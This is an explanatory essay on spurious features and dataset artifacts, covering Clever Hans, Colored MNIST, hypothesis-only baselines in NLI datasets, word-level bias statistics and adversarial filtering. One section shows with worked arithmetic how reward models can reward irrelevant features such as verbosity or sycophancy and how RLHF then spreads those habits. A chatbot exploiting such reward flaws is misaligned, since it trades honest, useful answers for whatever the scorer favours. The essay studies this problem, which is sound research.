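# Dataset artifacts and spurious features in learned models, from natural language inference to reward models

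## What spurious features are and why training picks them up

A spurious feature is a property of a model's input that predicts the correct label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. A common example is a program that sorts photographs of cows from those of camels. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so the program can get most pictures right from the colour of the ground alone, but it then misclassifies a cow in a desert. The same failure occurs in programs that classify sentences and in models that score a chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. Researchers have studied it under several names, including "shortcuts", "dataset biases" and "simplicity bias" (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*).

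### Why an ordinary test does not reveal the problem

In supervised learning a developer collects n examples, each with an input x and a label y, and adjusts the parameters θ of a model f until its predictions fit the labels. A loss function ℓ turns each prediction into a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice for classification is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label, which comes to 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.30 for a probability of 10%. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

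$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

This expression does not include the reason a feature correlates with a label, so the hump and the sand each count only by how much they lower the average. Ye and colleagues add that training will favour a spurious feature if it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the alternative. Deep networks tend to learn simple patterns, such as a background, even when a more complex one predicts the label equally well.

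Developers normally check a model on examples set aside at random before training. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, because memorised answers do not help with new pictures, but it cannot catch one that recognises camels by the sand around them. The random split gives the training and test sets about the same proportion of camels on sand, so a rule based on sand scores about as well on both. A bigger test set of the same kind only measures that score more precisely.

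Psychologists encountered this problem in animals long before it appeared in software. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The questioner usually knew the answer, so Hans could have been reacting to the questioner rather than counting. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested this in trials he described in *Clever Hans*. When people showed the horse number cards, he tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew what was on the card, and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody present knew. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. In *Shortcut Learning in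 Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) listed the "Clever Hans effect" among the older names for what they called shortcut learning, and argued that many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks were cases of it.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated shortcut learning with images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to sort them and did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to use the shapes' position rather than their appearance. At least three rules fit the original images, since the network could sort by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). These rules give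 the same answers on any image with the original layout, so testing on such images can't show which one the network learned. A convolutional network, whose design makes position hard to use, could not have taken the same shortcut, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data a model receives later. Moving the shapes is one example, and asking Hans a question when nobody present knew the answer is another. A shift does harm when it changes a correlation the model relies on, but many shifts don't change that correlation.

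### The terms, and the judgement they contain

A *core feature* is a property of the input that a model should use to perform the task, such as the shape of the animal in a picture or whether an answer is correct. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data, but a model should not rely on it for the task. A *dataset artifact* is a spurious feature introduced by the way people wrote, collected or labelled the data. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on spurious features, works on the usual test set and fails when the correlation between those features and the label changes. Spurious features, including artifacts, are properties of the data, while a shortcut is learned by a particular model, so a dataset can contain an artifact that some models trained on it never use.

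The word "should" in these definitions expresses a judgement. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, meaning that it arises by chance or because a third variable drives the other two. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon, and changing the tide would not make the night brighter, so the correlation is spurious in this sense. It is also stable, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well.

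Machine-learning researchers seldom apply the causal definition. Bell and Wang found very few who did in a first round of 65 papers on the subject. Most researchers instead objected to a correlation on one of four other grounds: that it was irrelevant to the task, that it would not hold on new data, that a person doing the task would not use it, or that using it would cause harm. A feature can be spurious on one of these grounds and not on another. Grass is irrelevant to what a cow is, but it will keep predicting cows for a farmer who only photographs them in one green field. For a program that sorts photographs by habitat, grass is the core feature. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people often have clear expectations about it. Researchers can measure how strongly a feature correlates with a label and what happens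 to accuracy when the correlation changes, but whether the feature is spurious depends on what somebody wanted the model to do.

### A worked example

Suppose a label takes one of two values, +1 or −1, equally often. A core feature c agrees with the label 80% of the time and a spurious feature s agrees with it 90% of the time. Once the label is fixed, whether one feature agrees says nothing about whether the other does. Seeing c = +1 multiplies the odds of the label +1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and seeing s = +1 multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best possible prediction is

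$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1)}{P(y=-1)} = (\ln 4)\,c + (\ln 9)\,s \approx 1.39\,c + 2.20\,s$$

Given enough data, a classifier of this form that minimises the average loss will learn these two weights. Because the spurious feature's weight (2.20) is larger than the other feature's (1.39), the classifier follows the spurious feature whenever the two disagree. The table gives the four possible cases, first for the training data and then for data where the spurious correlation has reversed, so that s agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

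| Core feature | Spurious feature | Share in training | Share after reversal | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with label | agrees with label | 72% | 8% | right |
| disagrees | agrees with label | 18% | 2% | right |
| agrees with label | disagrees | 8% | 72% | wrong |
| disagrees | disagrees | 2% | 18% | wrong |

The classifier is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time after the reversal. A classifier that used only the core feature would be right 80% of the time in both, but it would look worse during development because its accuracy on an ordinary test set would be ten points lower and its average loss would be 0.50 rather than 0.25. Collecting more data from the same source does not help, since that only brings the weights closer to 1.39 and 2.20.

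The example also depends on the core feature being imperfect. If c agreed with the label every time, the best rule would use c and could ignore s. When labels contain mistakes or the core feature is hard to detect, a spurious feature can predict the label better than the core feature does.

Colored MNIST, a dataset from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), applies nearly the same arithmetic to images. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the task here is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. According to *Fishr* (2021), the makers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model using only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. They then coloured the digits red or green so that colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data, 80% in the other part, and 10% in the test data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) reports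 that ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A model that ignored colour would ideally have scored 75% on both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In that version, the ordinary classifier is wrong 90% of the time once the colour correlation flips. These datasets are artificial, and a complete reversal is a harsh test, but they show that the failure can occur without a defect in the training algorithm, because relying on colour gives a lower average training loss than relying on shape.

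### From labels to preferences

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). The Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* contains 570,000 such pairs. In its examples, a soccer game with several men playing entails "Some men are playing a sport", a man inspecting a uniform contradicts "The man is sleeping", and a premise about two men smiling is neutral toward the hypothesis that they are laughing at cats on the floor. The label should depend on how the two sentences relate, but in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) classified about 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone.

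Chatbot developers have no such label for a good answer. They collect preference pairs instead: two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one a judge preferred. From these pairs they train a reward model, which gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) that stands in for the human judgement. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function σ of the difference between the two scores. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other,

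$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training minimises its average over all pairs. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

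A reward model is the classifier of the worked example with "which response did the judge prefer?" as the label. Suppose that in each pair one response is correct and one, possibly the same one, contains a year. Suppose also that judges preferred the correct response 80% of the time and the response with a year 90% of the time, and that the two tendencies are independent as before. The reward model with the lowest loss then gives 1.39 points for being correct and 2.20 points for containing a year. A wrong answer with a year beats a correct answer without one by 0.81 points, so the formula gives a 69% chance that a judge would prefer the wrong answer. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, name verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as more realistic candidates for spurious features in preference data.

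The simplest way developers use a reward model's scores is best-of-N selection, in which they draw N responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. If 10% of the language model's answers contain a year and N is 16, the reward model above will pick an answer with a year 81% of the time, because it does so whenever at least one of the 16 answers contains a year.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the scores change the language model itself. The model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the result close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact optimum of that trade-off:

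$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, the 2.20 points for including a year make the odds that an answer contains one nine times as high. If the reference model puts years in 10% of its answers, whether or not they are correct, the trained model puts them in 50%. Halving β, which weakens the penalty, raises this to 90%. Correct answers also become more common because they earn points, so a chatbot can get better at its task and pick up a useless habit in the same round of training.

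Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for r expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, and Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\ln \sigma\!\Big(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

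*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) motivates direct preference optimisation (DPO) by noting that a poorly trained reward model can harm every model trained on it. DPO removes the separate reward model but fits the same judgements under the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so learning a feature that predicts the judges' choices also lowers the DPO loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how over-optimisation of the reward would appear in DPO.

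Experiments with planted features have given mixed results. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant dates or words to the preferred answers in 10% or 90% of training pairs, among other manipulations, and trained Llama models of three sizes on the altered data. Going from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but in some settings it made little difference or even helped. On arithmetic problems, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred answers. On questions about a passage of text it did worse, with accuracy of roughly 0.30 to 0.34 against 0.40 to 0.48 in tasks with planted words or dates. One likely reason for the mixed results is that the preferred answer in the planted-word and planted-date data was always correct, so correctness predicted the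 label at least as well as the planted feature did. Human judges don't prefer the correct answer that reliably.

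## Inference benchmarks that can be solved without the premise

In 2018, three groups of researchers independently found that a simple program could often give the right label in the largest NLI datasets without reading the premise. This was possible because of how people had written the hypotheses. For SNLI, crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, read a photo caption from Flickr and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. The caption became the premise, and the sentences became hypotheses labeled entailment, neutral and contradiction. MultiNLI, a later dataset of about 425,000 pairs, extended the method to other kinds of premise, including fiction, personal letters, telephone speech and a report on the 9/11 attacks.

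Because each premise came with one hypothesis for each label, the premise alone gives almost no information about the label. The hypothesis alone should not give much either, since "A man is asleep" fits some photographs and contradicts others. Researchers check this with a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained on hypotheses and their labels without the premises. They compare its accuracy on new hypotheses with that of a majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most common label.

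Gururangan and colleagues got their 67% on SNLI with fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The majority-class baseline is 34.3%. On MultiNLI, fastText scored 53.9% on the test set with the same kinds of text as the training data and 52.3% on the one with different kinds, against majority-class baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

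### Which words give the label away

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word w and each label l. PMI compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w,l) = \log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)} = \log\frac{p(l|w)}{p(l)}$$

A word that is equally common under every label has a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of zero with each label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) reports that "sleeping" occurs 108 times in SNLI hypotheses, and that 88% of those hypotheses are contradictions. Contradictions make up a third of the data, so the PMI between "sleeping" and contradiction is ln(0.88/(1/3)), or about 0.97.

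A word that occurs only three times can easily land in the same class each time by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts before computing the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words and classes. With that correction, a word seen three times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of only 0.02 with that class, while a word seen 3,000 times, 88% of them in contradictions, has a PMI of 0.91.

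The strongest markers in SNLI point to a few habits that save a writer effort:

| Label | Typical words | What the workers probably did |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least | replaced a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | added a plausible detail or motive that the caption did not mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | denied the caption, or described something incompatible with it |

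Sleeping contradicts nearly any activity, so it is a convenient answer for an annotator who has to contradict hundreds of captions. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the many cats in contradictions to the many photographs of dogs. The instructions may also have influenced what annotators wrote. The example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, and both "animals" and "outdoors" became associated with entailment in the dataset. The neutral example had puppies running "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses became associated with neutral hypotheses.

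Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words or punctuation marks) are neutral, presumably because adding a detail makes a sentence longer. About half of those with five or fewer tokens are entailments.

Individual examples can be correct even in a dataset with these artifacts. "The woman is sleeping" does contradict a caption about a woman running, so a careful reader checking that pair would find nothing to correct. The problem is that words like "sleeping" appear disproportionately often with one label, which only becomes visible when somebody counts across the whole dataset.

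### Does the fault come from asking people to write?

*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) reached the same finding with an even simpler classifier, naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. It scored 63.3% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone. On SICK, an older NLI dataset, it scored 56.7%, exactly what always guessing the most common label would score. SICK's sentences also come from Flickr captions, but its makers altered them with hand-written rules instead of asking people to write new ones. Tsuchiya suggested this difference might explain the result.

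A hypothesis-only classifier's poor score on SICK might mean that the dataset has few artifacts, but the classifier also had much less to learn from, since SICK has only 4,500 training pairs compared with SNLI's 549,367. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lai and Hockenmaier in which negation and other word-level features predicted SICK's labels well.

Poliak and colleagues made a broader comparison by training a neural network on the hypotheses alone in ten datasets. People wrote the hypotheses in two of the datasets. In five others, a program produced or paired the sentences and people only judged them. Researchers made the remaining three by automatically converting data from other language tasks. The scores below are for the test sets, except for MultiNLI, which uses the development set.

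| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | people wrote hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | people judged pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | people judged pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | people judged pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | people judged pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | people judged pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
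| SPR | converted | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | converted | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | converted | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only model's gain over the majority-class baseline is largest on SNLI, and four of the eight datasets without human-written hypotheses show no gain. Poliak and colleagues still did not conclude that having people write hypotheses is the general cause. They had only two datasets with human-written hypotheses, and the baseline is low on both, which leaves more room for improvement than on ADD-1. On SPR, whose hypotheses were not written by people, the hypothesis-only model gained 21 points and beat the best published result (80.6%) for models given both sentences.

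The leaks in the converted datasets have other causes too. SPR contains hypotheses of the form "X was sentient", and a model can guess without reading the premise that this is true of experts and false of a campaign. Whether using such world knowledge counts as cheating depends on whether the makers wanted to test reasoning from the premise. The makers of FN+ produced some of the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in a word that was not a paraphrase, which gave ungrammatical sentences like "That is the way the system creations". The model had apparently learned to recognise bad grammar, since in samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses it correctly called entailed were grammatical, against 20% of those it correctly called not entailed.

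Unlike in the other datasets, each hypothesis in DPR repeats the premise with the pronoun replaced by a noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", so a person could judge it without seeing the premise. The classifier still scored no better than chance. A low hypothesis-only score can therefore mean that the classifier was too weak to use the information in the hypothesis, and a stronger one might do much better on the same data.

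### Whether full models use the leak

If a classifier that sees only the hypothesis scores well above the majority-class baseline, the hypothesis must contain information about the label. A model given both sentences does not necessarily rely on that information, since it can also use the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two. They called items "easy" if fastText had classified them correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" otherwise. They then tested three of the strongest NLI models of the time, DAM, ESIM and DIIN, all trained on complete premise-hypothesis pairs.

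| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The MultiNLI figures are for the test set with familiar kinds of text. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gap supports this conclusion but somewhat overstates the reliance. A model that copied fastText's answers would score 0% on the hard items, so models that scored around 70% were also using something else, most plausibly the premise. Some items may also be hard for unrelated reasons, such as mislabelling. A mislabelled pair tends to end up among the hard items because its wording fits the correct label rather than the recorded one. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) checked 300 SNLI pairs by hand in *Biases in Large Language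 Model-Elicited Text* and disagreed with about 7% of the labels.

Tsuchiya tested this more directly by taking two networks trained on complete pairs and replacing every word of the test premises with a symbol for "unknown word". The networks still scored 66.0% and 56.7% on the easy items, but only about 34% on the hard ones. So they had learned the hypothesis cues and could use them without the premise. But they had never seen a blank premise in training, and they may behave differently when given a real one. Using a similar test, *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021) found that BERT and RoBERTa, language models that first learn from large amounts of general text, relied less on the hypothesis than older models did.

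The cleanest way to test whether a model uses the premise is to keep the hypothesis and change the premise so that the correct label changes. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this by hand for 300 SNLI pairs. They chose pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. In one pair, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" and the premise described the girl walking an ox in a green field. They rewrote the premise to put her on the ox in the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give each edited pair its old label, which was now wrong.

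The RoBERTa model was trained on ordinary SNLI, including its artifacts. Its accuracy on the edited pairs was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, and 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. Its average was 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. A word-counting model that saw both sentences scored 16% on the edited pairs.

The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper is a little too strong. RoBERTa followed the premise most of the time, but it misclassified more than half of the originally neutral hypotheses when a new premise made them true. One possible reason is that these hypotheses still contained the added details that mark neutral sentences in the training data. They write that the model overcame the artifacts "in many, but not all, cases". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that models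 given the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

### What a low score leaves open

A partial-input test can also miss artifacts that depend on both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a version of SNLI that had one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Only the combination gave the label. With A in the premise, for instance, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. B meant something different after each of the other premise codes. If the data hold nothing but these codes, a classifier that sees one sentence can do no better than chance, while one that sees both can get every item right without understanding any English.

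They then looked for something similar in the real dataset. Their BERT classifier scored 70.1% from SNLI hypotheses alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise, which means it solved 15% of the items it had missed. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", and the classifier correctly answered "contradiction". Children in SNLI captions tend to smile at cameras, so "camera" is evidence in this dataset that nobody is crying, though a person would not treat it as such.

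Gururangan and colleagues had already found another such pattern in SNLI. Every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs, against 0.2% of the other pairs. No hypothesis-only baseline can detect word overlap, which later became the subject of a separate test called HANS. Passing a hypothesis-only test rules out one kind of leak, at least for a classifier of that strength, but the dataset may still contain other artifacts. The test is therefore also an imperfect tool for filtering datasets.

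### The same fault in newer data

Many developers now have language models write their training data. Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, using nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for hypotheses written by people.

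The models' hypotheses were far more repetitive than the crowd's. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 generated, which has about 44,500 contradictions. For each of the three models, ten selected words were enough to classify more than 60% of the hypotheses correctly, while on SNLI ten words barely beat the majority class. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses was also more accurate on GPT-4's (88%) than on new human ones (72%), so GPT-4's hypotheses contained the same artifacts as the crowd's, in stronger form.

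Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they checked, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. Checking labels for accuracy therefore does not protect against artifacts, and hiring more careful annotators may not remove them. These models were from 2023, and newer ones may vary their sentences more.

Fact verification has the same structure as NLI, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and a set of evidence in place of the premise. The evidence can support the claim, refute it, or provide "not enough information". Some ways of constructing examples for this third label make them easy to recognise. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained classifiers on scientific claims in which the "not enough information" examples had a fixed placeholder instead of evidence. The classifiers' F1 score for this label, which combines precision and recall,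 was 1.000 on new placeholder items. On items with related but insufficient evidence it was 0.000, because the classifiers never chose the label. Three different models gave this result in all five training runs each.

The placeholder was a deliberately extreme case, and a model that has seen only empty evidence could hardly have learned anything else. The result for unrelated passages is more informative because they at least look like evidence. A classifier trained on them recognised 22% of 54 insufficient-evidence items that people had checked, while one trained on closely related passages recognised 69%. Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model. Without extra training it did reasonably well on the harder items, scoring 0.793, but after training on placeholders had taught it an easier task, it scored 0.054. A claim-only baseline would have missed this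 artifact because it is in the evidence.

A classifier can separate the real articles from the fake ones in a popular news dataset without reading them. The dataset combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, and classifiers routinely score about 99% on it. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) got 99.1% with a simple linear model and 100% with a classifier trained on the "subject" field alone, because the real and fake articles have no subject labels in common. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. About 19% of the test articles were also exact copies of training articles.

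Removing all three giveaways lowered the F1 score only from 0.994 to 0.981, and it was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words. The remaining differences are in house style, such as how Reuters attributes quotations or how websites credit images, and they appear throughout the text.

Verma also applied his models to LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. All three did worse than a rule that labels every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the news articles about 415, so the change of format may explain some of that failure. The news collection could not have taught a model much about truth in any case, because no publisher in it supplied both true and false articles. A rule that identifies Reuters articles would fit the training data as well as one that identifies accurate reporting.

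## Whether a dataset can be made free of artifacts

To remove artifacts from a dataset, a developer needs a rule for recognising them. Most people would agree that the word "cat" should not predict contradiction. But film reviews containing "terrible" really are mostly negative, and researchers disagree about whether a model that learns this has learned a shortcut. The answer determines which examples a cleaning procedure should change or remove.

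### A test for single words

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict position that no single word should carry information about the label in a task meant to test language understanding. They call such a task a competency problem. "Amazing" can occur in a negative review, for instance sarcastically or after "not", so a competent reader needs the rest of the text. Their claim is limited to data for training or testing understanding, and they accept that a system built only to sort film reviews would benefit from using "amazing".

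If a dataset met this standard, each word would appear equally often with every label, apart from chance. The test measures how far a word departs from that:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the uniform rate, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three labels. In the counts from Poliak and colleagues, "sleeping" has n = 108 and p̂ = 0.88. The denominator is then 0.045 and z is about 12, so the share is about 12 standard deviations above the uniform rate. Gardner and colleagues used a 1% significance level, corrected for testing 28,000 words, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5.

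The table compares this statistic with PMI, the measure that Gururangan and colleagues used. The last two words are invented.

| Word | Occurrences | Share with one label | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping" | 108 | 88% | 0.97 | 12 |
| a rare word | 3 | 100% | 1.10 | 2.4 |
| a common word | 30,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 9.8 |

Without a correction for rare words, PMI ranks the rare word first and gives a very low score to the common one, which the z-statistic flags. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z-statistics for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

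Such small departures seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a language model trained on SNLI and, for each label, compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that a one-word input is very unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently within a sentence.

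### Why larger datasets fail the test

To explain where these correlations come from, Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who draws examples from an ideal source, in which half of the texts containing "amazing" are positive. The writer discards a fraction r of the negative ones, perhaps because they sound odd. The share of positive texts among those that remain is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

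With r = 0.1, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. After 900 occurrences of "amazing", z would be about 1.6, too small to notice. It would pass 5 at about 9,000 occurrences and reach 16 at 90,000. Collecting more data from the same writer leaves the share at 52.6% and only makes it more certain that the share differs from 50%. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, since one person's habits can cancel another's, but it does not remove habits they share, such as those they pick up from the instructions.

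This argument makes artifacts nearly unavoidable in large datasets, but partly because of how the test works. With enough data, any departure from the uniform rate becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter much to a model. Gardner and colleagues also made exceptions to the strict definition in the same paper. When they applied the test to a grammar task, they said that some strong correlations were not artifacts, including the pair "have" and "of", because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in modern English.

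### Words that the label depends on

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that the strict definition treats as one. A word is informative if it predicts the label by itself. The label is invariant to a word if changing only that word leaves the label unchanged. He uses a toy grammar of restaurant reviews to show that a word can have either property without the other.

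Suppose 80% of reviews about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then helps predict that a review is positive, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" does not make the review negative. A model that relied on the word would fail on reviews by people who prefer sushi. Now suppose four kinds of review are equally common: "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing". "Great" appears in one positive and one negative kind, and so does "wasn't", so neither word alone helps predict the label. Yet replacing "great" with "disappointing", or "wasn't" with "was", reverses the review's meaning.

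| Word | Predicts the label by itself | Changing it changes the label | Flagged by the word test | Label should ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza", where reviewers like pizza | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "terrible", in ordinary reviews | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "wasn't", in the balanced reviews | no | yes | no | no |

The two accounts differ on "terrible" but not on "pizza". On the strict view, a good dataset would contain as many positive reviews with "terrible" as negative ones. Eisenstein argues that "terrible" correlates with negative reviews because it expresses a judgement, so the correlation should hold in most new data unless the word's meaning changes. He grants that a model that relies on negation being rare would do badly on text where negation is common. He also shows that removing every single-word correlation requires an exact balance even in his toy grammar, and that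 the number of conditions grows with the grammar. A word that fails the test is therefore only a candidate artifact, and someone who knows the task has to decide whether the label should depend on it.

The word "not" fits neither account well. Adding it to a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so the label is not invariant to it. Yet its link with contradiction was one of the findings that drew researchers to the subject, and according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), that link does not hold in text written under more natural conditions. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) puts such features in a separate class because the label depends on them, but a model may still rely on them too much. A model that ignored "not" would misread sentences, so erasing the word from the data would not solve the problem. *On the Limitations of Dataset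 Balancing* (2022) describes the same difficulty for whole datasets, where too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place and too much discards meaningful signal.

### Removing what a model finds easy

Adversarial filtering avoids the question of definition by letting a model choose what to remove. The best-known version, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a collection of commonsense problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI in these steps:

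1. Train RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data and set those examples aside.
2. Use the trained model to turn every other premise-hypothesis pair into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Pick 50,000 pairs at random, train a simple linear classifier on their embeddings, and have it predict the labels of the rest. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
4. Score each pair by how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got its label right.
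5. Remove the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, leaving out any with a score below 0.75.
6. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than 10,000 pairs reach 0.75.

Filtering reduced the training data from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. The next table shows accuracy on the original data, accuracy after training on a random subset the same size as the filtered data, and accuracy on the filtered data.

| | Original SNLI | Random subset | Filtered SNLI |
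|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The ten-point drop in human performance suggests that the filter also removed examples that were easy for good reasons. In one removed pair, the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles". Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Gardner and colleagues add that discarding whole examples because of one word is wasteful, and that the data could lose words like "nobody", whose SNLI examples are nearly all labeled contradiction.

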